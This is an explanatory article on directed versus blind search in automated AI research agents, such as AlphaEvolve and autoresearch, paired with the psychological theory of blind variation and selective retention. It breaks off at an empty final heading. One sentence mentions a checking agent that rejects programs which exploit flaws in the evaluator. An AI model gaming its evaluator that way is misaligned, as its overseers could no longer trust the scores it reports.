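# Directed versus undirected search in automated AI research agents

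## How research agents search, and what makes a search directed

An AI research agent is a system that proposes ideas, tests them in experiments and uses the results to choose what to do next. Nearly all current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text and code to continue a prompt. Researchers have used these agents to find mathematical constructions, speed up software and improve the training of other AI models. The agents try many ideas, most of which fail, and keep the ones that score well.

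A good result from an automated research agent doesn't show how the agent found it. The agent may have tried the idea because it had worked out something about the problem, or it may have tried so many ideas that one of them had to work. Search is directed when knowledge of the problem makes the agent more likely to generate proposals that will work. In undirected search, the agent varies its proposals without knowing in advance which will work, and success depends mostly on selecting the good ones afterward. The contrast predates these agents. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that human discovery itself rests on trials made without foresight of their success. Agents are easier to examine than human discoverers because their prompts, proposals and scores can all be logged.

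### The loop

Every research agent repeats a short cycle of proposing, implementing, scoring and selecting. Suppose the task is to train a small language model as well as possible in a fixed time. The agent makes a proposal, which is one candidate idea, program or method to test, such as making the network deeper. It then changes the training script to match. An evaluator, which is the test, script or judge that scores proposals, runs the new script and measures how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. A selection rule determines whether the change is kept, and the cycle starts over. The scaffold is everything people build around the agent's language model to make it work this way: the prompts, steps, tools and memory.

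The score an agent optimizes is usually a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted a contest in which people try to train a small model to a given level of prediction error in the shortest time. They fixed the agents' training time at 25 minutes and rewarded low error instead, so that all experiments would take equally long. They measured the time needed to reach the contest's error level only for the top solution.

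An agent that uses a proxy score to compare a hundred variants on the same data may keep one that scores well by luck. A held-out test, on data or tasks that played no part in the search, guards against this. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its 18 machine-learning tasks. The agent sees only validation scores for 100 steps, and the framework then runs the best program once on test data the agent has never seen. The benchmark also gives all agents the same code editor and the same system for running experiments, so they differ only in how they choose what to try next.

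*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes an agent as a search policy, which picks the candidate to work on, and a set of operators, which modify it. Either part can be sophisticated or crude regardless of the other. A very simple policy may be paired with an operator that uses a model trained on most of the research literature. Much of the confusion over whether agents search blindly comes from looking at only one of the two parts.

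### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest design is best-of-N sampling, which draws N independent proposals from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It is barely a loop, because no proposal depends on how another one fared. If each proposal has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 2 percent, the chance that at least one of fifty proposals succeeds is about 64 percent.

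Si and colleagues tried this with fifty ideas per model before building anything more elaborate. One task was to improve a method for teaching a small model to solve math problems. The unmodified method reached 48.0 percent accuracy, and the best of fifty ideas from Claude-4.5-Sonnet, an Anthropic model, raised that to 60.4 percent. On the task of lowering prediction error, the best of fifty ideas from Claude-4.5-Opus reduced the error only slightly, from 3.255 to 3.237. The first version of The AI Scientist, an early research agent, worked in nearly the same way. According to Zou and colleagues, it wrote a list of ideas at the outset and tested each in its own short series of runs, and no idea could draw on the results of another.

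### Hill climbing

Hill climbing builds each attempt on earlier ones by changing the current best solution and keeping a change only if the score improves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of joining as many pairs of 50 points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. The search starts from a random graph, adds or removes a line, keeps the new graph if it scores better, and repeats until no small change helps. The final graph is a local optimum, which means it scores better than every graph one small change away, but it may be far from the best possible. Pure hill climbing cannot leave a local optimum.

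In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a well-known agent of this type called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It has three main files. The first is a page of instructions written by the human. The second is a script containing the model, optimizer and training loop, and is the only file the agent may edit. The third contains the data preparation and scoring code, which stays fixed. Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of validation text, and the agent keeps its edit only if the score falls. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

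*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one two-day run, the agent conducted 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent.

A success rate as low as one in 35 points to undirected search only if uninformed edits to the same script would succeed about as rarely. We can't infer that chance rate from the figure, and it could be even lower, because a random change to working code usually breaks it.

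Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning AI models automatically. These methods mostly choose changes by random variation or evolutionary rules. Karpathy replied that his agent was a language model writing arbitrary code, "learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". His agent does use an old keep-or-discard rule, but getting the edits from a language model is new.

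Tree search is similar to hill climbing but keeps a branching record of solutions, so it can return to an earlier branch when the current one stalls. Zou and colleagues describe several agents that work this way. AIDE usually improves the best working solution and sometimes repairs a broken one. AIRA chooses branches using a rule from game-playing programs that weighs both a branch's average score and how rarely the search has visited it. The second version of The AI Scientist always expands the best-scoring solution in its current stage. It also uses a language model to keep a journal of past successes and failures, which it includes in later prompts.

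### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions, produces variants of the better or more unusual ones, and repeats. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, did this with short programs, and its successor AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) does it with whole files of code. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve's controller samples a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The language model returns a diff, which is a list of passages to cut and their replacements. The controller applies the diff to make a child program, the evaluator runs the child, and the child enters the database with its scores.

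Novikov and colleagues illustrate the rewriting step with a program that classifies images. The prompt contains an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796, the current one with 0.862, and a request for a new idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". Because the network has only three blocks, the language model proposes adding more so that the network can learn more complex features. It also adds a penalty on large weights to keep the bigger network from fitting noise. In evolutionary terms, this rewrite is a mutation. Georgiev and colleagues stress that AlphaEvolve's mutations are "not random character flips" but intelligent modifications that draw on the logic of the parent program and the user's advice.

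The database needs rules about what to keep. If it kept only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be closely related, and the search would settle on one approach too early. As is usual, the database in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a system modeled on AlphaEvolve, ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. A more elaborate method, MAP-Elites, uses a grid whose axes are features of the programs and keeps the best program in each cell. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, uses a five-by-five grid, with one axis for the length of the code and the other for how much it differs from other programs. A mediocre program can survive there if it is the best in its cell, and it may later lead to a better one.

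Separate subpopulations, or islands, serve the same purpose. Each island evolves independently, and the islands occasionally exchange their best programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve both adopted islands to avoid premature convergence.

Choosing parents involves the same compromise between using what works and trying something else. The version of OpenEvolve that Zou and colleagues tested takes 70 percent of its parents from an archive of top programs, 20 percent at random from the island, and 10 percent from the island with probability proportional to score. Baidu's LoongFlow (Wan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoother rule, picking each program with probability proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the program's score and τ is the temperature. If two programs score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one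 becomes the parent 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and 52 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. LoongFlow raises the temperature when its population grows too uniform.

For most of their mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that searched for a mathematical object instead of building it directly. Each program had a budget of, say, 100 seconds to improve on the best object so far, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could thus produce a program that quickly went through millions of candidates. This method can put an undirected search inside a directed one, because the language model uses information from its training to design a search procedure that may then test candidates without any knowledge to guide it.

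Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. FunSearch used small models, did not benefit from larger ones, and put little in the prompt beyond previous solutions. AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models and gives them far more context. The roughly thousandfold drop is consistent with better-informed proposals reducing the number of samples needed. But AlphaEvolve also evolves longer programs and can spend hours evaluating each one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from knowledge.

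### Free-running agents

In most systems of the kinds described so far, a fixed program outside the language model runs the search. It picks the parent, calls the evaluator and applies the rule for keeping or discarding candidates. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) calls this arrangement "LLM as Optimizer" and contrasts it with a modern coding agent that plans for itself, uses tools across a whole code repository and calls on sub-agents. Karpathy's autoresearch is between the two, since the agent runs the loop itself but follows a keep-or-discard rule set by a page of human instructions.

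Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, removed the outer program. In their system, ReASearch, the evaluator is one tool among several, and the language model decides when to use it. In one task, the agent has to write better instructions for a second, "student" model. It chooses how many training examples to try a draft on and reads the student's full answers to them. It can then ask for a validation score, reported as a single accuracy figure so that the agent has less opportunity to tailor its draft to particular validation questions. It may check a promising draft again, go back to an older one, or stop exploring. At the end it reviews the whole history and picks the final instructions, which need not be the draft with the highest validation score.

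In the instruction-writing and program-writing tasks, more than 70 percent of ReASearch's tool calls ran Python code, which the agent used between evaluations to compute statistics over its logs or test parts of a program in isolation. The agent also keeps a file of lessons about what worked, what failed, and what to try next. Li and colleagues write that such habits emerge without any external controller. No controller sets the order of the agent's actions, but the scaffold does contribute to these habits, because the system prompt includes guidance about the domain and the scaffold periodically prompts the agent to consult or update its lessons.

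Some systems combine the two approaches. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* keeps the evolutionary database but uses a coding agent to rewrite programs, and that agent can consult the database as it works. A second agent rejects programs that exploit flaws in the evaluator.

### A worked algorithm

The execution-guided search of Si and colleagues, from January 2026, contains most of the elements above. They ran it on the two tasks already mentioned, with a batch size N of 80 for lowering the prediction error of a small language model and 50 for improving a method for teaching math.

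1. In round 0, ask the language model for N ideas, run them all, and record each idea with its reward.
2. In each later round, collect from the record every idea that beat the baseline, meaning the score of the unmodified code.
3. Look up the exploitation rate for this round in a preset schedule. That percentage of the N new proposals goes to exploitation and the rest to exploration.
4. To exploit, show the model ideas that beat the baseline and ask for new variants that combine their strengths.
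5. To explore, fill the prompt with a random sample of all earlier ideas and ask for completely new ones that differ from them.
6. Run the whole batch, add the results to the record, and begin the next round.

The exploitation rate starts at 50 percent in round 1, so a batch of 80 consists of 40 variants on earlier successes and 40 departures. The rate rises gradually in later rounds. At 80 percent, the same batch would hold 64 variants and 16 departures. The reasoning is that the record contains little worth refining early on, and a new idea near the end leaves few rounds to improve it.

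Round 0 is plain best-of-N sampling. The later rounds resemble evolutionary search more than hill climbing, because every idea that beats the baseline can contribute to the next generation and the current best gets no special treatment. Exploration is also directed, because the model sees a sample of earlier ideas it might otherwise repeat, including failures, and is instructed to try something different.

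Two runs show what the exploiting half does. On the math-teaching task, Claude-4.5-Sonnet found that the training method worked better in this setup without some of its usual corrections. It built on that finding in every later round and reached its best result, 69.4 percent, by round 2, after carefully tuning numerical settings. On the other task, Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving until round 9, when it combined several changes to the network's design with new settings and an averaging trick, and reduced the error to 3.1407.

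### Where guidance enters

An agent's proposals can draw on knowledge of the problem from the model's training, the prompt, or feedback from earlier attempts. A system can be directed with respect to one of these sources and undirected with respect to another. Most disputes about whether an agent is "blind" are about which source to consider.

Training makes an agent's language model more likely to propose some ideas than others, even before the agent has seen any results. This initial spread of proposals for a task is the model's prior, and it is never uniform. In a test by Si and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-30B produced 128 ideas for lowering the small model's prediction error, and 51 of them were versions of two stock suggestions, which were to swap one normalization method for another or to average the model's saved states over the course of training. A uniform draw is hard even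 to define for research ideas in plain language, because they don't come from a fixed list like the menus of network parts that older AutoML methods often searched.

Further training changes the model's prior over ideas. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more frequent, and used the measured result of each idea as the reward. After 68 rounds, the two stock suggestions made up 119 of 128 ideas. The average reward had risen, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. The training made the search more directed only in the sense that the model became much more likely to propose ideas whose code runs and earns some reward. It did not help the model find ideas better than any before, and it made the ideas less varied.

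The clearest example of a prompt directing a search comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid, q points on a side, such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the grid's q² points. They then reran the experiment and told it that a construction leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out that order of points, though with a smaller constant factor, and later matched the stated figure. For q near 10,000, ignoring constants, the hint raised the number of points left out from about 92,000 to a million. The prompt gave the target but no method for reaching it. One rerun on one problem cannot show how large such effects usually are, but Georgiev and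 colleagues also found across their problems that expert advice in the prompt nearly always led to significantly better results.

Some additions to a prompt don't supply this sort of knowledge. A 2026 Anthropic study calls one of its conditions "directed" because each of several parallel agents starts from a different broad topic. Assigning topics spreads the agents out, which may be useful, but someone can assign a topic with no idea whether it will lead to anything good. The search is then no more directed, in the sense used here, than it was without the topic.

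**Feedback.** Earlier results can change a search's starting point and which modifications the agent proposes from there. In the graph puzzle, they change only the starting point. The hill climber keeps each improved graph and starts from it, but still picks the next line to add or remove at random. An agent that reads why its last five edits failed, and avoids a sixth that would fail for the same reason, is also using earlier results to choose its modifications. The designs differ mostly in how much they allow this second use of feedback.

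| Design | Starting point of the next proposal | What the model can see of earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | The original problem | Nothing |
| Hill climbing | The current best solution | That solution, and a log if the scaffold supplies one |
| Evolutionary search | A parent from the database | The parent, some other programs, and their scores |
| Free-running agent | Whatever the agent picks | Logs, outputs and its own notes |

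The entry for hill climbing covers versions of the same agent that follow the same keep-or-discard rule but differ considerably in how much feedback influences the next idea. Karpathy describes autoresearch as learning from previous experiments. In the version that Zou and colleagues tested, there is no journal, and only the current best program persists from step to step.

The quality of the score also matters. In a problem about how many cylinders can all touch one another, a score that only counts the touching cylinders would not show how close a failed arrangement came. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead. The search became faster and more successful because the agent, though no more capable, got more information from each failure.

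Wan and colleagues write that existing systems such as OpenEvolve treat the language model as a black box that mutates code at random, producing a "random walk", whereas their system, LoongFlow, turns mutation into directed testing of hypotheses. In LoongFlow, a planner reads the plans and summaries attached to a program's ancestors and writes a plan for the next change. An executor turns the plan into code. A summarizer then compares the plan with the outcome and records advice for the next generation. Georgiev and colleagues call the mutations of AlphaEvolve, the model for OpenEvolve, intelligent, but the two groups mostly mean different things. Georgiev and colleagues are referring to what the language model has learned from its training and is given in its prompt, while Wan and colleagues are referring to the lack of any step that works out why an attempt failed. "Random walk" is too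 strong, since systems like AlphaEvolve do show the model earlier programs with their scores. Wan and colleagues were also describing their competitors, which gave them a reason to overstate the difference.

### Ten ideas, two of which work

As a baseline for measuring the value of direction, suppose there are ten possible ideas, two of them work, and the test never errs. An agent that picks ideas uniformly at random, with replacement, has a 2/10 chance of success on each test, so it needs 1/(2/10) = 5 tests on average to find a working idea.

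Suppose the agent is four times as likely to draw each of the two good ideas as each of the eight bad ones. If each good idea has a weight of 4 and each bad one a weight of 1, the good ideas hold 8 of the total weight of 16, and the average number of tests needed to find one falls to 2. If the agent's knowledge is wrong and makes each good idea only a quarter as likely as each bad one, the good ideas hold 0.5 of 8.5, or 1/17, and the agent needs 17 tests on average.

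These figures assume that the agent may draw the same failed idea again, as independent samples from a language model do. An agent that never repeats a failed idea does better. Its failures are the bad ideas it draws before the first good one. Under uniform draws, each bad idea has a 1/3 chance of coming up before both good ones, so on average 8/3 failures precede the first success. Under the helpful weights the chance is 1/(1 + 4 + 4), or 1/9, and under the misleading weights it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3.

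| How the agent draws | Average tests, repeats allowed | Average tests, no repeats | Chance that best-of-5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 5 | 3.7 | 67% |
| Good ideas four times as likely | 2 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Good ideas a quarter as likely | 17 | 6.3 | 26% |

Memory hardly helps the agent with good weights, but it reduces the number of tests the agent with bad weights needs from 17 to about 6. Feedback can therefore make up for some of what a prior lacks. Best-of-N sampling has no feedback, so it depends entirely on the prior and the prompt. Real agents gain less from memory alone, because they choose from far more than ten ideas and a failed idea has endless near-duplicates. To learn from a failure, they have to work out which other ideas it rules out.

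A model may favor the two good ideas because it understands the problem, or because they are popular in its training text and happen to work this time. The average is 2 tests in both cases, but the results would differ if the problem changed so that two other ideas were the good ones. A model that understood the problem would shift its weights and still need about 2 tests. If it were only following a habit, it would keep favoring the original two ideas, which now fail, and would need 8 tests on average, more than an agent drawing uniformly.

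## The theory of blind variation and selective retention

An agent that proposes a good idea out of habit can look just like one that understands the problem. Psychologists and philosophers have debated a similar question about people since 1960, when Donald Campbell published an article on "blind variation and selective retention" in *Psychological Review*. Campbell held that every real gain in knowledge requires producing ideas without foreseeing which will succeed, then testing them and keeping those that pass. In his account, people do most of this testing in thought, checking ideas against a mental picture of the world and dropping the poor ones before acting on them.

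In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton connects the theory to the problem in Plato's *Meno* of how people can acquire new knowledge unless they already have some idea of what they are looking for. On Campbell's account, they only need to be able to recognize a good answer when they produce one. The philosopher Alexander Bain made much the same point about inventors in 1855. He thought their only hope was to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

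### What "blind" means

Campbell gave what he called connotations of "blind" but never defined the word exactly. Variations must be "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence", and individual trials must be "uncorrelated with the solution". A correct trial is therefore no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one.

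Blind trials need not be random. Someone who tries every combination of a lock in order from 000 to 999 uses no randomness, but the search is blind because the order has no connection with the right combination. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* extends the term to fully deterministic processes, provided they are so complex that no one can predict their outcome.

The trials also don't have to be equally likely, although Campbell's wording suggests they do. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, calls that wording misleading and turns to biology for a better definition. Some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate, but biologists still call mutation undirected because an organism's need for a mutation doesn't make that mutation more likely. Kronfeldner borrows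 a formal version from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A mutation from A to a is directed if it is more likely than the reverse mutation, and if it is more likely *because* a is fitter. By this definition, a search can favor some proposals over others and still be undirected. The open model devoted 51 of its 128 ideas to two stock suggestions, but that preference counts as direction only if it came from some knowledge of what would work.

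In 1974 Campbell proposed a different word, "unjustified", for ideas that a person cannot know in advance to be worthwhile. Kronfeldner points out that this is a much weaker condition than being undirected. A chemist's educated guess is unjustified because it may fail, but it isn't undirected, because the chemist's knowledge made them more likely to think of it than of a worse guess. If "blind" means unjustified, it applies to every idea that isn't certain to work, including ideas whose choice was influenced in any way by knowledge, which wouldn't be blind if the word meant undirected.

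### Where foresight comes from

Scientists clearly don't guess at random, but Campbell argued that whatever narrows their search is knowledge gained from earlier trials. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post about Campbell's theory, quotes his discussion of one example, the Logic Theorist, an early computer program from Herbert Simon's work on problem solving. The program kept any step that made a logical proposition more similar to its target and discarded steps that made it less similar. Campbell called such selectivity "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort". The rule saves a great deal of searching but, like hill climbing, misses solutions that require moving away from the target first. Campbell wrote that new discoveries beyond what the rule covers "must be produced by a blind generation of alternatives".

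According to the post, Campbell meant that only the search within the space the rule leaves open is blind. Another blogger thinks Campbell counted the rule itself as blind because it might fail. The post's reading fits Campbell's sentence better and is more useful, because on the other reading every fallible agent is blind, so the word wouldn't distinguish one agent from another.

Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, give the most detailed account of how trial and error could produce guidance. They begin by accepting that scientists are well guided, since an astronomer studying asteroids at least produces conjectures about asteroids and not about some unrelated subject. They suggest that part of the explanation is "hidden chaos", meaning that a scientist may have tried and rejected many ideas unconsciously, considered them and forgotten, or made a lucky guess and invented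 the reasons afterward. They compare this to a confidence trick in which a swindler mails one prediction about a match to half of a list and the opposite prediction to the other half, then writes again only to the half that received the correct one. After a few rounds, the remaining recipients have seen only correct predictions and think he can see the future.

Stein and Lipton think hidden guesses can't explain every discovery. They find it implausible that Kepler reached his laws of planetary motion that way, just as no single set of mutations produces a wing. Biologists explain wings by earlier structures that were useful for something else, such as a half-wing that trapped insects. Heuristics, meaning anything that restricts which hypotheses a person produces, play the same role in thought. For example, a chemist puzzled by one compound first considers explanations that worked for similar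 ones. She may have found that heuristic by using a more general one, and that one by using another, but Stein and Lipton argue that the chain must end in either something innate or a blind guess that happened to work.

Innate heuristics are awkward for the theory. Stein and Lipton reject one possible defense, that these heuristics are also products of blind variation because biological evolution produced them. They imagine creatures born with every belief they will ever have. Evolution produced these creatures too, so the defense would classify their thinking as blind even though it is entirely preprogrammed. A theory that counts such thinking as blind doesn't describe how thinking works.

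Their argument also applies to language models. A model's prior comes largely from people's records of what worked and what didn't, so much of what it knows could be traced to trial and error. By that reasoning, every research agent's search would be "blind", however the agent chose its next experiment. But whether a search is directed depends on how the agent's knowledge affects its current proposals, wherever that knowledge came from.

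### Simonton's formulas

Simonton thought the debate had lasted half a century because neither side had defined creativity or blindness, and proposed to describe every idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the probability that the person will generate the idea at the outset.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the person knows about that usefulness beforehand. It is 0 for complete ignorance, 1 for certainty, and somewhere between for a hunch.

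All three are subjective because they describe one person's situation and judgment. A classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier illustrates them. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. Tying an extension cord to one and carrying it to the other is an obvious solution, with high *p* and *v*. Tying pliers to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum works just as well, but few people thought of it without a hint.

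An idea's creativity, *c*, is its originality times its usefulness times its surprise:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Its sightedness, *s*, is high when the idea is likely, useful and known beforehand to be useful:

s = p · u · v

The values below are invented to show how the formulas behave.

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
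| Surprising | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Educated guess | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Known failure | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lucky guess shows why Simonton includes *v*. Without it, the lucky guess would be as sighted as the routine idea, because both are likely and both work. Simonton's example is a woman who habitually calls heads and happens to be betting on a coin weighted toward heads. She wins often, but she doesn't know that the coin is weighted.

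For a whole set of *k* ideas, Simonton defines sightedness as the average of the individual values:

S = (1/k) · Σ pᵢuᵢvᵢ

Simonton gives *S* a range from 0 to 1, but it can't exceed 1/*k* because the probabilities of rival ideas sum to at most 1. Someone who is certain to produce the one right answer out of four, and knows it is right, scores only 0.25. Simonton replies that such a person would generate only one idea, making *k* effectively 1. Anyone using *S* to compare two agents would still have to decide which unproposed ideas to count. Using the sum of the individual values instead avoids that problem.

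The 2013 paper defines blindness as 1 minus sightedness. The known failure in the table has a sightedness of 0, so it counts as totally blind, which is odd because the person knows it won't work. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) drops that definition and makes blindness depend on *v* alone, so the known failure is no longer blind at all. The change also brings "blind" close to Campbell's "unjustified", since it now describes what a person doesn't know about an idea rather than how they came to produce it.

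### How much is true by definition

Simonton's main conclusion is that creativity falls as sightedness rises. The easiest way to test this is to leave out *v*, as he does to show that the conclusion still holds. Creativity is then (1 − p)u and sightedness is pu. The two add up to *u*, so among equally useful ideas one must fall by exactly as much as the other rises, and no observation of people thinking could show otherwise.

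With all three numbers the relation is looser. For a fully useful idea, u = 1 and

c = (1 − p)(1 − v) = 1 − (p + v) + s

For a given *s*, p + v is smallest when *p* and *v* are equal, where it is 2√s. Creativity therefore can't exceed (1 − √s)². This ceiling is 0.25 at a sightedness of 0.25 and 0.01 at a sightedness of 0.81, and it is lower for less useful ideas. The definitions alone therefore imply that a highly sighted idea can't be highly creative.

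Below the ceiling, creativity and sightedness can rise together. The educated guess in the table is both more sighted and more creative than the lucky guess. The two correlate perfectly across ideas that all have *p* = *v* = 0.5 and differ only in usefulness, because both then equal *u*/4. Simonton, however, asks whether anyone could conceive of a case in which they correlate positively, and answers, "It would not seem so." The negative correlation he expects depends on how *p*, *u* and *v* vary. If they vary independently and all values are equally likely, it is about −0.30. If *p* and *v* still vary this way but every idea is fully useful, it is about −0.71.

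Simonton anticipated the charge that his theory is a tautology. He writes that the statement "all bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition and tells us nothing, whereas a plot of creativity against sightedness has an interesting triangular shape. Sighted ideas all have low creativity, while blind ones range from worthless to brilliant. He also expects very few ideas to be highly creative, because multiplying three fractions seldom gives a large number. Both results follow from the formulas, and the plot in the 2022 article shows 10,000 hypothetical combinations of the three values, not real ideas. By then Simonton conceded that the theory "now seems like a tautological proposition", and he offered predictions about behavior to compensate.

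The formulas also use "creative" in a narrower sense than most readers would expect. According to Simonton, two inventors independently came up with the same design for a water wheel, one by adapting an earlier invention and the other after a lucky accident. Only the wheel that came from the accident counts as highly surprising and therefore highly creative. A research agent that worked out a new theorem step by step, and was confident of it before checking, would also score close to zero for creativity, even if no one had ever known the theorem. Under the formulas, directed search can still find things that are new to the world.

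### Coupling, expertise and intention

In 1972 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described variation and selection as decoupled in biological evolution but coupled in science. The factors that favor a mutation play no part in producing it, whereas a physicist who knows what a theory must explain, and how colleagues will test it, uses that knowledge to come up with the theory. Toulmin thought that an account of science could still be evolutionary despite this difference. The philosopher L. J. Cohen replied that an account with coupled variation was no longer evolutionary.

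Stein and Lipton side with Cohen on that point, but they deny that science needs coupling. They say data influence a scientist's heuristics, which then restrict the next conjecture. But this seems to describe coupling. If the results that refuted the last hypothesis also shape the next one, selection is influencing variation, even if it does so through a heuristic. Kronfeldner makes a more helpful distinction between constraints left over from past selection and the direct effect of the current environment. An agent that avoids very large learning rates because of warnings in its training text is working under a constraint left over from past selection. If it lowers the learning rate because its last run failed to converge, variation and selection are coupled in the present search.

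The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in 1998 that creative people's variations are sighted. Simonton replies that Sternberg never defined sightedness, and that it could mean two things. It might mean that an expert goes straight to an answer already known to work, as a mathematician does with the quadratic formula, but no one would call such routine work creative. Or it might mean that an expert never considers ideas already known to fail. For example, no chemist today would explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things. Simonton accepts that this happens very often but considers it trivial.

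Ruling out bad ideas can shorten a search substantially, even if the agent can't tell which of the remaining ideas will work. In the earlier example with two good ideas among ten, an agent that knows enough to exclude six of the bad ones draws from the remaining four and needs two tests on average instead of five. The agent that favored the good ideas four to one gained the same amount.

Other critics complained that the theory leaves no room for intention. The philosopher Paul Thagard wrote that "theories have people trying to make them better" and genes don't. Stein and Lipton answer that wanting to solve a problem either changes which ideas a person produces, and so works as a heuristic, or doesn't affect variation. This reply is sound and also applies to prompts. An instruction to lower a model's prediction error gives an agent a goal, but the agent needs further knowledge, from training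 or elsewhere, to turn the goal into better proposals.

Subrata Dasgupta, a computer scientist, objected in 2004 and again in 2011 to treating creativity as a Darwinian process. Simonton largely conceded the point. In the 2022 article, he blames his own earlier work for calling the theory Darwinian and for equating blind variations with random ones, neither of which Campbell had done. The idea doesn't need Darwin, since Bain's version appeared four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin bought Bain's book while he was writing the *Origin* but never read it.

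### Whether blindness comes in degrees

Kronfeldner holds that variation can be directed to different degrees, but is undirected only if the selecting factors don't influence it at all. Since scientists' problems plainly influence their hypotheses, Kronfeldner concludes that the hypotheses aren't blind. Simonton calls this inference fallacious. He points out that literal blindness has degrees, because a person with 20/250 vision sees less than one with 20/200 vision, and adds that the theory isn't bound by the biologists' definition.

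Kronfeldner and Simonton disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both accept a scale that runs from no influence of knowledge to complete foresight, and both put most human thinking somewhere in the middle. Kronfeldner uses the word "blind" only for the end where knowledge has no influence, while Simonton applies it in varying degrees to everything short of complete foresight. Kronfeldner describes the debate as "much ado about almost nothing" because the two sides agree on the important facts. Kronfeldner also rejects the appeal to hidden chaos for lack of evidence. That seems fair for human discovery, since no one can examine guesses that a person made unconsciously or has forgotten.

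Simonton's formula, however, leaves out the causal requirement in Sober's definition. Sober requires the fitter variant to be more likely *because* it is fitter. Simonton replaces "because" with *v*, but multiplying *p* by *v* records only that an idea was both likely and known to be good. Suppose an agent begins every project by adding a popular normalization method out of habit, and would also correctly predict, if asked, that the method will help. With p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9, the proposal's sightedness is 0.81. Yet the agent would have proposed the method even if it had expected it to fail. Its knowledge did not cause the proposal, so the proposal is undirected by Sober's test. A high sightedness score is therefore weak evidence of directed search until someone changes what the agent knows and checks whether its proposals change too.

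### Whether ideas compete

In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Liane Gabora (2011) makes an objection that doesn't depend on the meaning of "blind". She argues that selection needs a set of variants that compete under the same criteria. A person's successive ideas don't form such a set, because each idea changes how the person understands the task and therefore the standard for judging the next. Gabora imagines a designer who can't think of a new kind of chair, goes home, and throws beanbags with his baby. The next day he looks at the same design and sees that a large enough beanbag would fit a whole body. His conception of the problem has changed, without any choice between variants, and Gabora calls this process honing.

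In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Simonton argued that an artist's old sketches remain available, as those for Picasso's *Guernica* did, so ideas that arrive one at a time can accumulate into a pool from which the artist later chooses. Gabora answers that an artist who returns to a sketch sees it differently and judges it by different criteria. This is persuasive about painters, but in many research agents ideas do compete under the same criteria, as when an agent runs fifty of them through one fixed evaluator. In evolutionary search, each program also inherits code from its parent. Gabora's description fits better where an agent can revise its aims or choose its tests.

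Gabora also argues that selection explains little once knowledge has biased the generation of ideas. On this view, creative minds generate "few possibilities intelligently", and a theory of selection applies only if such biases are negligible, because otherwise they account for the improvement. Knowledge does explain part of the improvement, but selection can still matter when the biases are not negligible, and one can measure how much each contributes. In the ten-idea example, favoring the good ideas raises the chance that a single draw succeeds from 20 to 50 percent, and keeping the best of five such draws raises it to 97 percent.

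Gabora adds that if the theory gives up its link with Darwin, it is unclear what it offers beyond other accounts in which people first generate ideas and then explore them. Simonton replies that the term "blind" makes explicit that the person doesn't yet know whether the idea will work, which phrases such as "generate and test" only imply.

### What observation could decide

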